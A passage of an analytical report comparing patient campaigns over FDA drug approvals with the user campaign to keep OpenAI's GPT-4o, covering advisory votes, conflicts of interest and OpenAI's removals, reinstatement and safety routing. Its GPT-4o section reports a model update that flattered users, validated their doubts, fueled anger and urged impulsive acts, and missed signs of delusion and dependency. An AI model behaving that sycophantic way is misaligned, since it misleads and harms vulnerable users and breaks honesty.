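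The Alzheimer's Association, the largest American charity for the disease, urged patients and carers to testify to the FDA advisory committee reviewing aducanumab. In November 2020, ten of the committee's 11 members voted that the favorable trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA still granted accelerated approval the following June, on the ground that the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its staff had told the committee they were not relying on amyloid. Three committee members resigned in protest.

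Biogen and its partner Eisai gave money to the association. But the association says that drug companies supply only about 1 percent of its income, and it called Biogen's price of $56,000 a year "simply unacceptable", so the donations are a poor explanation for its support. Two House committees found more to criticize inside the FDA. In a 2022 report, they counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the agency and Biogen in a single year, and faulted the agency and the company for jointly writing a briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA had spent nine months considering the drug for ordinary approval, then switched to accelerated approval in about three weeks. According to Forrest and colleagues, the committees called this a "substantially abbreviated review process".

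Medicare refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials, and few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen said it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so researchers never found out whether it worked.

Advocates had argued that people in the early stages of a fatal disease could not wait years for another trial. Large, completed trials of two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, later supported them on one point. Both drugs cleared amyloid and modestly slowed decline, so amyloid was a more promising measure than many critics of aducanumab believed.

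### AMX0035, 2022

ALS, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, destroys the nerves that control movement and usually kills within two to five years. In a 24-week trial with 137 patients, those who took Amylyx's drug AMX0035 declined about 2.3 points less than those on placebo on a 48-point scale of everyday function. In March 2022, patients told the FDA's advisory committee that they would accept greater risk for a chance at treatment, but the committee voted six to four against the drug.

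MDedge writes that the FDA approved the drug six months later anyway, but omits a second committee meeting. The FDA called the committee back in September, and one of Amylyx's chief executives promised to withdraw the drug if a larger trial, already under way, failed. This time the committee voted seven to two in favor, and the FDA approved the drug within weeks.

The ALS Association had given the company about $2.2 million, raised through the Ice Bucket Challenge, to develop AMX0035, and it was due a repayment if the drug reached the market. That was a conflict of interest, but the repayment was a minor motive compared with its members' wish to stay alive.

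The larger trial followed 664 patients for 48 weeks and found in March 2024 that the drug did no better than placebo. Amylyx withdrew it the next month. The campaigners had been wrong, and insurers and patients had spent about $380 million on the drug in 2023 alone. Even so, the approval was easier to defend than eteplirsen's, because the first trial had kept its placebo group to the end, the side effects were mostly mild, and the FDA could expect a clear answer soon. Patients had the drug for 18 months before they learned that it did not work, while those taking eteplirsen have waited ten years for an answer.

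### Flibanserin and Even the Score, 2015

Flibanserin treats distressingly low sexual desire in women who have not reached menopause. The FDA rejected it in 2010 and 2013 because the benefit was small and the drug could cause sleepiness, low blood pressure and fainting. In 2014 its owner, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, and other companies developing similar products backed a campaign called Even the Score, which women's groups joined. The campaigners accused the FDA of sexism, saying it had approved 26 drugs for men's sexual problems and none for women's. The count was misleading because it listed many testosterone products separately, and none of the 26 was approved for low desire in men.

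In June 2015, the advisory committee voted 18 to 6 for approval with safeguards. On average, women taking flibanserin had 0.5 to 1 more satisfying sexual experiences a month than women on placebo. The FDA approved the drug that August, and within two days Valeant agreed to buy Sprout for about $1 billion. At first the label ruled out drinking any alcohol. In 2019 the FDA relaxed this to advice on how long to wait after a drink or two before taking the drug. In December 2025 it extended the approval to postmenopausal women under 65.

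The best argument for flibanserin was about choice, since low sexual desire isn't fatal. Women who suffered from it had no approved alternative, and they could judge better than officials whether a small improvement was worth some risk of fainting. That argument is reasonable if women get accurate information, and flibanserin did at least beat a placebo. The charge of sexism, however, put pressure on the FDA without giving officials any information about the drug.

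### Alosetron's return under restrictions, 2002

The dispute over alosetron was about safety, since trials had shown that it worked. Doctors prescribed it to women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhea. The FDA approved it in February 2000, and its maker, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew it that November. By then the FDA had reviewed 70 serious cases, 49 of ischemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply, and 21 of severe constipation. Ten of the patients had needed surgery and three had died.

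Women who had relied on alosetron formed the Lotronex Action Group, named after the drug's brand, and pressed the FDA to bring it back. Irritable bowel syndrome is not fatal, but some of them said that without the drug they could not hold a job or safely leave the house, and that nothing else had helped. Because they had lived both with and without it, they knew much more about its benefits than people who are hoping for a drug they have never tried, but they could not know how often it would injure others.

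In June 2002 the FDA allowed alosetron back on these conditions:

- Only women with severe, long-lasting symptoms who had already tried other treatments could take it.
- They started on half the original daily dose, and stopped if four weeks on the full dose had not helped.
- Doctors had to enroll in a prescribing program and declare that they could recognize and manage the complications.
- Doctor and patient both signed a form setting out the risks, and the doctor put a special sticker on each prescription.

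This arrangement limited the drug to the people with the most to gain and excluded those with mild symptoms, but it did not make the drug itself much safer. Tong and colleagues (2013), some of whom worked for the company then selling alosetron, reviewed nine years of reports and estimated about one case of ischemic colitis a year for every 1,000 patients. But far fewer women were now taking it, and those who did knew what to watch for. In 2016 the FDA dropped the stickers and signed forms and relied more on training for doctors and the label's warnings. Of all these decisions, the one on alosetron offers the most useful precedent for an AI company whose users want a retired model back.

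### Elevidys

Sarepta's next Duchenne product, a gene therapy called Elevidys, is a single, irreversible infusion that costs $3.2 million. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in June 2023. *Sarepta sinks as Elevidys misses DMD endpoint in confirmatory trial* (Carey, 2023) reports that the drug's confirmatory trial missed its main goal that October. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for gene therapies, still widened the approval in June 2024, overriding his own reviewers. He found the secondary results "compelling" and cited the lack of other treatments, MDedge reports.

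In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, and families and politicians protested. Within about ten days the agency let the company resume shipments for boys who could walk. Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, lost his job around the same time, partly because of the uproar, and returned a month later, according to the regulatory news service AgencyIQ. In November the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its strongest type of warning.

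The families had a good argument against a complete halt, because both boys who died had lost the ability to walk, and the final label made the same distinction. It is less certain whether Elevidys works. In January 2026, Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (PPMD) shared encouraging three-year results from Sarepta, but as PPMD (2026) explained, the company had compared the treated boys with similar boys from other studies. It no longer had a placebo group, because the boys who started on placebo had received Elevidys after a year.

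### AMT-130 and the 2026 rare-disease framework

A similar weakness affects AMT-130, a gene therapy that surgeons infuse into the brains of people with Huntington's disease, which is inherited and fatal. No approved treatment slows the disease. In September 2025 the therapy's maker, uniQure, announced that 12 patients on a high dose had declined 75 percent more slowly over three years than similar people outside the trial. An essay on the medical website KevinMD (2026) used this result to argue for quick access, saying that a decline that takes an untreated patient one year would take a treated patient about four.

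FDA officials were not persuaded, and in March 2026 they advised uniQure to run a randomized trial in which some patients would have sham surgery, according to Global Genes' *FDA Wants Additional Study from UniQure for Huntington’s Disease Gene Therapy* (2026). Reuters reported that one senior official told journalists AMT-130 was a "failed product". Campaigners responded with two petitions with more than 48,000 signatures and, by their own count, more than 11,000 messages to Congress. In June the FDA reversed its position and agreed that the three-year results could support an application for accelerated approval, according to Global Genes' *FDA Reverses on UniQure’s Huntington’s Disease Gene Therapy* (2026).

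The petitions may have helped, but the FDA's leadership had also changed. Prasad had left, and the commissioner, Marty Makary, had resigned. Bell (2026) linked the reversal to their departure in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*. BioSpace's *UniQure plans Q3 submission for Huntington’s gene therapy after FDA reverses course* reported that several other companies had good news from the agency at about the same time. New leadership explains that pattern better than a campaign about one disease does, though the new leaders also wanted to repair relations with rare-disease groups.

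The evidence has since become harder to interpret. In September uniQure (2026) reported that after four years the 12 patients had declined 44 percent more slowly than an updated comparison group on the main measure, a result that could be due to chance (p = 0.144). On a narrower scale of everyday abilities, the slowing was 61 percent and the statistical evidence was stronger (p = 0.008). The company said the updated group made the therapy look worse than it was, because many people's data were missing and the healthier ones had remained. With the earlier comparison group, the main figure rose to 54 percent (p = 0.041). uniQure may be right about the bias, but a randomized control group would have avoided the dispute over which people outside the trial to use for comparison.

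The FDA accepted the application in November and aims to decide by May 1, 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. uniQure is preparing a confirmatory trial with about 200 people. Two-thirds will get AMT-130 and the rest will get standard care. Nobody will have sham surgery, so patients will know whether they received the therapy, which could influence how well they seem to cope with daily life.

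The agency also plans to change how it reviews treatments for rare diseases in general. Its leaders met 15 advocates in June. The advocates urged them to rethink indirect measures and trial design for small groups of patients, according to Pink Sheet's *Rare Disease Groups Tell US FDA Endpoint, Biomarker, Adcomm Reforms Needed*. Three of the officials wrote in FDA's *Lessons Learned from our Roundtable with Rare Disease Advocates* (2026) that they were "not lowering the bar". On October 14, 2026, the FDA announced its Rare Disease Framework Initiative, which should make reviews more flexible, according to Jensen (2026) in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said in FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026) that the agency would fit its approach to the disease, the type of product and the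 available evidence, and would involve patients earlier. Seventy-five members of the rare-disease community had given their views at a public meeting.

Tailored standards make sense for a disease with a few dozen known patients, where a conventional trial is impossible. Duchenne and Huntington's are not that rare. Sarepta found 228 boys for ESSENCE, and uniQure expects to find 200 people for its next trial. The framework will do harm if officials start to assume that controlled trials are impossible for every rare disease.

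### Money, testimony and willing officials

The seller's money had the most influence in the case of flibanserin, where companies paid for the campaign itself. Disclosing such funding helps because officials can then ask whether the campaign would exist without it.

Disclosure does not correct for sincere testimony from a selected group. Suppose that 300 boys take a useless drug and one in six happens to decline unusually slowly. Fifty families can then truthfully say that their son is doing better than his doctors predicted, and they are the families most likely to come to a hearing. Even if nobody has lied or taken money, officials may hear mostly from these families, and they would have to seek out the other 250 to correct for this.

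Officials may also want to approve a drug regardless of any campaign. Marks overrode his reviewers on Elevidys, and the FDA worked so closely with Biogen on aducanumab that patients' pleas were probably not decisive. A campaign can still matter by giving officials a sympathetic public reason for what they already intended to do. An executive who hopes to bring back a profitable chatbot could use a petition in the same way. The best protection is to make whoever overrules the reviewers publish the reasons, including what later result would reverse the decision. Before AMX0035 was approved, Amylyx promised to withdraw it if a later trial failed, and when the trial did fail, the company withdrew the drug within a month.

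## Statistical evidence on advocacy, funding and FDA decisions

Case histories cannot show how often campaigns change FDA decisions, because officials usually had other reasons for what they decided. Comparing hundreds of drugs might answer the question, but few researchers have tried. Most of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed measure the speed of FDA decisions. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter's research program produced five of the 15, and Mary Olson's produced three. Studies within a program sometimes shared data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies. The review found no study that tested whether lobbying by members of Congress, or the movement of staff between the FDA and drug companies, affects approvals.

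### How waiting costs could speed up a decision

Carpenter's *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) offers the main theory of how a campaign might work. It treats approval as a decision about when to stop studying a drug. Officials want to keep their reputation for protecting the public, and recalling a dangerous drug does not repair the damage done by approving it. Each month they can approve the drug or keep studying it. More study may reveal a danger, but it also has a waiting cost, because patients, reporters and the company all want an answer.

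A simplified version of the rule needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the drug is dangerous, given everything the agency has found so far.
- *d* is the chance that another month of review would expose the danger, if there is one.
- *L* is the damage to the agency if it approves a dangerous drug.
- *c* is the waiting cost of one more month.

The agency keeps reviewing as long as

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

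and approves the drug once the left side is no longer greater than the right. The left side is the damage it can expect to avoid by looking for another month.

Suppose that *p* is 10 percent, *d* is 50 percent and *L* is 100 points. Another month of review is then worth 0.10 × 0.50 × 100 = 5 points. If patients are quiet and the agency's penalty for a month's delay is 3 points, it continues the review. If it finds nothing that month, the chance that the drug is dangerous falls to about 5.3 percent, a further month is worth only 2.6 points, and the agency approves the drug. If a campaign had raised the penalty to 8 points at the start, the agency would have approved the drug immediately, a month sooner.

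Out of 100 such drugs, 90 would be safe, and the campaign would get them to patients a month earlier. The other ten would be dangerous, and officials would have caught five of them in the extra month. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the 90 drugs help patients in a month and how much harm the five do. The waiting cost, *c*, measures neither, and an equally loud campaign for a useless drug could raise it just as much. A campaign can also bring officials new evidence, as some AIDS activists did, but that changes *p* rather than *c*.

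Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, worked out a fuller version in which evidence arrives continuously and the agency keeps revising its estimate of how much harm a drug does. It approves the drug when, for the first time,

estimated harm ≤ δ*A* − *W*(*t*)

Here *A* is the political payoff from approving, and δ is the rate at which the agency discounts the future, so δ*A* is what it loses by delaying the payoff by one period. *W*(*t*) is the value of waiting for more information, which shrinks toward zero as the agency learns. The payoff grows with the number of patients and the number of people who will press the agency on each patient's behalf, and it is smaller if patients already have another drug. When a campaign raises *A*, the agency tolerates a higher estimate of harm and tends to approve sooner. It will also approve some drugs it would otherwise never have approved,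 so in this model pressure can affect whether a drug is approved as well as how soon.

Under the model, big drug companies might get quicker decisions for two reasons, even if they haven't captured the FDA. The agency knows more about companies that apply often, so it has less to learn about them. And the first drugs for a disease, which big companies are more likely to make, arrive when patients are pressing hardest. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested these ideas on 766 drugs submitted from 1979 onward, including ones the FDA had not approved. The two factors explained as much as 70 percent of large companies' advantage. The researchers also looked at companies' lobbying budgets and found no consistent sign that political influence helped, so a quick approval for a rich company is weak evidence of capture. AIDS drugs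 fit the model, since pressure eased after the FDA approved AZT in 1987, and until 1992 the agency took longer to approve later drugs that were arguably better.

### Rich patient groups, media coverage and faster reviews

Carpenter tested the 2002 model on 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were faster when the richest patient group for the disease had more money, and when the media covered the disease more. Review times did not depend on which party held power. Many small groups seemed to help less, perhaps because they found it hard to coordinate, as Forrest and colleagues note.

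This is what the theory predicts, but wealth and press coverage are only rough measures of campaigning. A rich charity may also pay for research and help companies find trial volunteers, which would strengthen the drug applications for its disease. Newspapers may write more about a disease because a promising drug is on the way. In either case, reviews could be faster even if nobody at the FDA felt any pressure. Few of the 15 studies accounted for the strength of the evidence for each drug, so these explanations are hard to rule out.

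The statistical method in Carpenter's 2002 paper also assumes that a drug's chance of approval changes smoothly over time, when in fact approvals pile up just before deadlines. Congress gives the FDA six months to review the most important drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) showed that this mismatch can badly bias the results, and named the 2002 paper as one that used such methods. The link between advocacy and approval speed may well be real, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

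Deadlines also provide some of the little evidence on whether rushing makes decisions worse. In a 2012 study that Forrest and colleagues summarize, Carpenter and others found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to later need the strongest type of safety warning or leave the market for safety reasons. That pressure came from a timetable rather than from patients, but if officials review drugs less carefully to meet a deadline, they might also do so to end a protest.

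Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. Olson and Carpenter's team disagree about why these fees sped up reviews. Olson found that the fees cut the average review time by 34 percent, beyond the effect of the extra resources they bought. Carpenter's team credited the extra staff, estimating that every 100 additional employees shortened approval times by 3.3 months, regardless of who paid them. If Olson is right, depending on companies for money changed how the agency behaved, whereas Carpenter's explanation implies that taxpayers could have achieved the same speed by funding the same staff.

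### Speed, outcomes and committee votes

A study of approval speed can miss the campaigns that matter most. If patients persuade the FDA to approve a good drug two months early, it counts as a fast approval, although the drug would have reached the market anyway. Flibanserin, which the FDA rejected twice and then approved after a company-backed campaign, could count as a slow one. Researchers have to compare approvals with rejections to find out whether campaigns change decisions, and they also need to know which drugs worked to tell whether campaigns improve those decisions.

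Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which an advisory committee voted. The FDA went against the committee's advice 22 percent of the time, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, and in three-quarters of those cases it was the more cautious of the two. Favorable testimony from the public had no detectable link with whether the FDA departed from the advice, nor did media coverage or committee members' conflicts of interest.

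This is evidence against the idea that sympathetic crowds regularly push the FDA into overruling its advisers, but it is weaker evidence that testimony has no effect. The percentages imply about 83 disagreements, and the FDA was more lenient than its committee, as people campaigning for a drug would want, in only about 21 of them. A modest effect could easily go unnoticed in so few cases. The study also could not detect cases where testimony had already swayed the committee. Three members abstained on eteplirsen after parents' stories moved them. If a hearing turns a no vote into a yes and the FDA then follows the vote, the case appears in the data only as agreement between the agency and its advisers.

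Winning over a committee is worthwhile if its vote influences the FDA. Stéphane Lavertu and David Weimer (2011) tried to measure that influence using drugs and medical devices that the FDA considered between 1997 and 2006. The larger the share of members who voted yes, the more likely the FDA was to approve the product and the sooner it did so. Forrest and colleagues consider this the only study in their review designed to estimate the influence of votes rather than count how often the agency agreed with them. Lavertu and Weimer also found that the FDA was more likely to call a committee when the product was new or when patient groups were active, so the drugs that go before a committee are not typical.

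Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covered 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 88 percent of the votes they could classify. Its decisions on new drugs were as follows:

| | Committee voted for approval | Committee voted against approval |
|---|---|---|
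| FDA followed the vote within a year | 85% | 88% |
| FDA's position still matched the vote in November 2022 | 97% | 67% |
| Median time from vote to approval, if approved | 74 days | 700 days |

At any given moment after the vote, a drug still waiting for a decision was about nine times as likely to win approval if the committee had backed it. But Daval and colleagues point out that agreement does not prove influence. The committee may have persuaded the FDA, or its members may have foreseen what the FDA would do. The agency may also have set up the meeting to favor the answer it wanted.

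The long follow-up matters because the FDA eventually approved a third of the new drugs that committees had voted against, usually without asking the committee again. Zhang's team followed each drug for only a year, which explains why they found the FDA more cautious than its advisers when the two disagreed. Many of the later approvals may have been justified, since companies had time to gather better evidence, but companies also had time to organize support. Eight drugs came back to a committee for a second vote, and the FDA went on to approve all of them. For six of the eight, including flibanserin, the committee changed its vote from no to yes.

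FDA advisory committees now hold fewer public hearings. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, reported 38 meetings across all FDA advisory committees in 2024 and 11 in 2025 up to November 6. Campaigners who lose the chance to speak in public can still meet officials privately or appeal to Congress. Those contacts leave fewer records, so future studies may find it even harder to measure what campaigns achieve.

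### Who testifies

Leah Rand and colleagues (2025) read the records of 161 FDA drug advisory meetings held between 2015 and 2023, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*. They found 1,481 testimonies from 1,217 people, and 82 percent of the testimonies supported approval. Patients and their relatives gave 48 percent of the testimonies, clinicians 21 percent, public health advocates with no tie to a particular disease 13 percent, and patient advocates 10 percent. By comparison, the committees that Daval's team studied backed 68 percent of new drugs.

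Support for approval was 99 percent among patients and relatives with experience of the drug, so the FDA would probably hear much the same thing about a good drug and a bad one. A committee can still learn from their testimony which symptoms matter most, or what risks patients would accept. Public health advocates were the only group in which most testimonies (72 percent) did not support approval.

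In the same study, 43 percent of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, typically money from a drugmaker to them or their organization. The true share may be higher, because the FDA asks for disclosure but does not require it. Speakers who disclosed a conflict were 11 percent more likely to support the drug. Since overall support was 82 percent, this implies that more than three-quarters of speakers who disclosed none also supported approval. Company money therefore cannot be the main reason that hearings are so one-sided.

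Earlier studies found a similar or stronger link. Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues (2019), in *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, summarize a study by McCoy and colleagues of 112 appearances by patients and advocates at meetings about painkillers and anesthetics. The odds of supporting the drug were about six times as high for speakers who disclosed a conflict of interest, but with so few appearances, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 29. In a study of 103 speakers at meetings about cancer drugs, 30 percent disclosed a financial tie, and none of those who opposed a drug reported a tie to its maker.

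Most of the conflicts disclosed in McCoy's study were travel and other meeting expenses, which don't show that the money changed what these people said. A company that pays for a patient's flight will naturally choose someone who did well on its drug, and that patient would probably have praised the drug anyway. But the payments still affect who can afford to come, because patients whose health got worse on the drug have to pay their own fare.

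### Who funds patient groups

Patient and consumer representatives sit on the committees and can often vote, so their ties may matter more than those of speakers. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports ties to any drug-company money in 38.0 percent of 234 meetings, and ties to the maker of the drug under review in 10.7 percent. Kanter and Mankowitz looked up the groups in which each representative was active in the year of the meeting, then checked those groups' reports and websites for donations.

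The real figures are probably higher, because when Kanter and Mankowitz could not find a group's donors for a given year, they assumed it had no drug-company donors that year. But they counted a small donation the same as one a charity depended on, and the 38 percent includes companies with no stake in the decision. Some companies may have preferred a rejection. In an older study that Khabsa's team summarize, 61 appearances by patient and consumer representatives involved a conflict of interest. Only seven of those conflicts were with the maker of the main drug under discussion, and the rest were with its competitors.

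Drug-company money is common among patient groups in general. Rose and colleagues (2017) surveyed American groups, most of them small, and found that about two-thirds took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. About 12 percent got more than half their income that way. McCoy and colleagues (2017) looked at the largest groups, with revenues of at least $7.5 million, and found that 83 percent took industry money. Khabsa and colleagues pooled studies from several countries and found that the median share of groups with industry funding was 62 percent in questionnaires and 75 percent in studies of websites. Among groups known to have such funding, a median of only 29 percent acknowledged it on their websites.

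These figures measure how often patient groups and representatives are exposed to companies' influence, not whether that influence affects what they say, how they vote or what the FDA decides. On the committee for nervous system drugs, for example, a consumer representative with ties to an industry-funded group was present at 88.9 percent of meetings, the highest share of any committee. Yet the committee voted against eteplirsen, aducanumab and, the first time, AMX0035. One representative among a dozen or so members can tip a close vote, but the FDA approved those drugs after its advisers had resisted them, so bias on the committee is a poor explanation for the approvals.

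Studies of how committee members vote come closer to measuring an effect, although most members are scientists or doctors. Two older studies, covering meetings from 2001 to 2004 and from 1997 to 2011, found that members with conflicts of interest were more likely to vote for the company's product. More recent work has mostly found no link. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, analyzed 476 votes on drugs for digestive diseases and found that members with ties to the drug's maker voted much like everyone else. But only 33 of the votes involved such a tie, so the true effect could be anything from half the usual odds of a yes vote to more than twice those odds. Stricter rules may also be part of the reason for the recent findings. In 2007 Congress limited the FDA's freedom to let members with conflicts take part,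 and in this sample no members had ties to the drug's maker from 2006 onward.

The strongest evidence linking funding to a group's position comes from outside drug approval. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drafted guidelines on prescribing opioids for chronic pain, patient groups' positions were closely associated with whether they had received money from opioid makers, according to Khabsa and colleagues. This link could partly reflect companies' choice of which groups to support. The American Pain Foundation, which defended opioids, got 90 percent of its 2010 funding from drug and device companies and shut down in 2012 after senators asked about it. A group that depends on sellers to exist is a clearer case of capture than a large charity with a few corporate donors.

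Researchers may be able to get better evidence on the effect of testimony. When more people ask to speak at a hearing than there is time for, the FDA may draw lots, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*. Some hearings would then have more favorable testimony by chance, whatever the quality of the drug. If the FDA kept lists of everyone who applied, researchers could check whether committees voted differently when the draw favored a drug's supporters.

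## How OpenAI responded to the campaign for GPT-4o

Few AI models have had an organized campaign behind them, so researchers can't compare hundreds of decisions as they have with the FDA. They can instead study one case closely, and GPT-4o's is the best documented. OpenAI released the model in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, by the independent researcher Yiwen Wu (2026), reports that it remained ChatGPT's default for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original one.

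### The April 2025 update and its withdrawal

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that its staff called HH. It flattered users so freely that they began posting its answers as jokes. When one user asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, the model replied that it "has potential", Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

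Users wanted the flattery to stop. OpenAI monitored their reaction over the weekend, and late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began withdrawing HH. The withdrawal took about a day.

OpenAI said it had made HH sycophantic by focusing on short-term feedback, and that releasing it despite expert testers' doubts was "the wrong call". It promised to test future updates for sycophancy and to let problems with honesty or personality block a release even when users rated the model highly. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

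The withdrawal did not remove the problem, because OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Altman had already written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. But OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements over earlier versions in math, science and coding, so it made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people. Public ridicule had worked against flattery absurd enough to screenshot, but it did much less about milder flattery, which a user could easily mistake for good judgment.

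### Removal and return, August 2025

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Old conversations reopened in GPT-5. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. OpenAI wanted to simplify a confusing menu. Most people had never switched from the default model, and GPT-5 came with a router that would pick a suitable model for each request.

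Users asked for GPT-4o back, and Altman agreed within about a day. On August 8 he promised to restore it for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. He wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models (quoted in Willison, 2025). On August 12 he announced that GPT-4o was back by default for all paying users and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model again. Free users did not get it back.

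OpenAI said it had misjudged its customers, and gave this as the explanation for both the removal and the reversal. Altman wrote that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 did better in most ways, according to the NE Herald. Turley called the removal "a miss", TechBriefly (2025) reported. At a dinner with journalists, Altman said OpenAI had expected almost everyone to welcome an upgrade and had not considered the attachments some users had formed, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Ticong pointed to a commercial reason, which was that people were cancelling their subscriptions.

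Some of the anger had little to do with GPT-4o. GPT-5's new router broke down for much of launch day, and Altman said this made the model seem "way dumber" than it was. A user who got a poor answer that day had good reason to want the old model back, whatever they thought of its personality.

OpenAI brought back the GPT-4o that people had been using until August 7, which continued from GG, rather than HH, which it had withdrawn in April. The campaign therefore revived a model that OpenAI considered less safe than its replacement, though not the most notorious version. Days before launching GPT-5, the company had conceded, in a passage that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Wu notes that it also presented GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding what it called "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

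### Safety routing, September 2025

OpenAI then tried to keep the model while limiting the harm it could do. On September 2, shortly after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with a user in acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. Late that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that GPT-5 was answering some of their messages.

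Turley confirmed on September 27 that OpenAI was testing the system. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he said that the system responded to "sensitive and emotional topics", that it switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the model in use when asked. The Decoder observed that these topics included far more than acute distress. For example, someone planning a novel with GPT-4o might mention that her father died last month, get one reply from GPT-5, and then return to GPT-4o for the next chapter.

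Protesters wanted adults to get the model they had selected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and said that the menu of models had become "basically UI theater". Some suspected that OpenAI was saving money. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a user claimed to have screenshots of GPT-5 answering messages that were not sensitive. Such screenshots could show that the router made mistakes, but not why OpenAI had built it.

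The protesters had a stronger case about secrecy. On August 8 Altman had promised to make it clearer which model was answering, yet seven weeks later users still had to ask which one it was. OpenAI could have labeled every rerouted reply and still protected people in distress. Turley defended the rerouting system as a way to handle such conversations with extra care, and OpenAI did not withdraw it in response to the protest.

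OpenAI was more accommodating about tone. In mid-October Altman said that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Later that month he took questions on a livestream, where those about GPT-4o outnumbered all others, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished. Many came from people who feared losing their favorite chatbot to the new safeguards. Altman replied that the model was causing some users "harm that they really didn't want", but he promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now.

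### Retirement from ChatGPT, February 2026

That promise lasted about three months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It gave three reasons: newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities that GPT-4o's users had asked for, nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2, and retiring old models would let the company focus on the ones most people used. OpenAI did not mention harm in the announcement.

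OpenAI wrote that 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not define "users." In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated that this meant about 100,000 people. It could mean 800,000 if OpenAI was referring to weekly users. The Journal put the number in the hundreds of thousands.

Whichever total is right, the 0.1 percent appears to be a share of all users, including those on the free version, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. Paying users also had to select the model from a submenu at the start of every new chat. Someone who used it twice a week would not be counted on most days, and someone who preferred it but stopped selecting it would not be counted at all. The figure is good evidence that few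 people used GPT-4o daily by January 2026, but a poor measure of how many preferred it.

People briefed on the decision gave the Journal a further reason. They said OpenAI officials had stated in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found it hard to contain its potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move users to safer models. This is plausible, because the model's tendency to mirror and encourage people seems to have caused both their attachment to it and the harm. A router can detect a message about suicide, but it has less to detect when the model spends weeks agreeing that a user has made a great discovery, since each reply looks harmless.

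The Journal reported that the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had collected about 300 cases of delusions, most involving GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was more harmful than other models, because it was the default for more than a year and so would account for most cases even if it were no worse. To compare the models, researchers would need the number of cases per user or per hour of conversation.

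Campaigners signed more than half a dozen petitions asking OpenAI to cancel GPT-4o's retirement. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the shutdown, the host told him that the chat was getting thousands of messages about the model. Altman did not discuss the retirement, but said that relationships with chatbots were now something "we got to worry about more". Some users tried to train their own copies of GPT-4o by using it through the API.

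OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, as planned. Some business customers could keep using it until April 3 inside Custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots they had built on it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Everyone else had 15 days' notice, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of "plenty".

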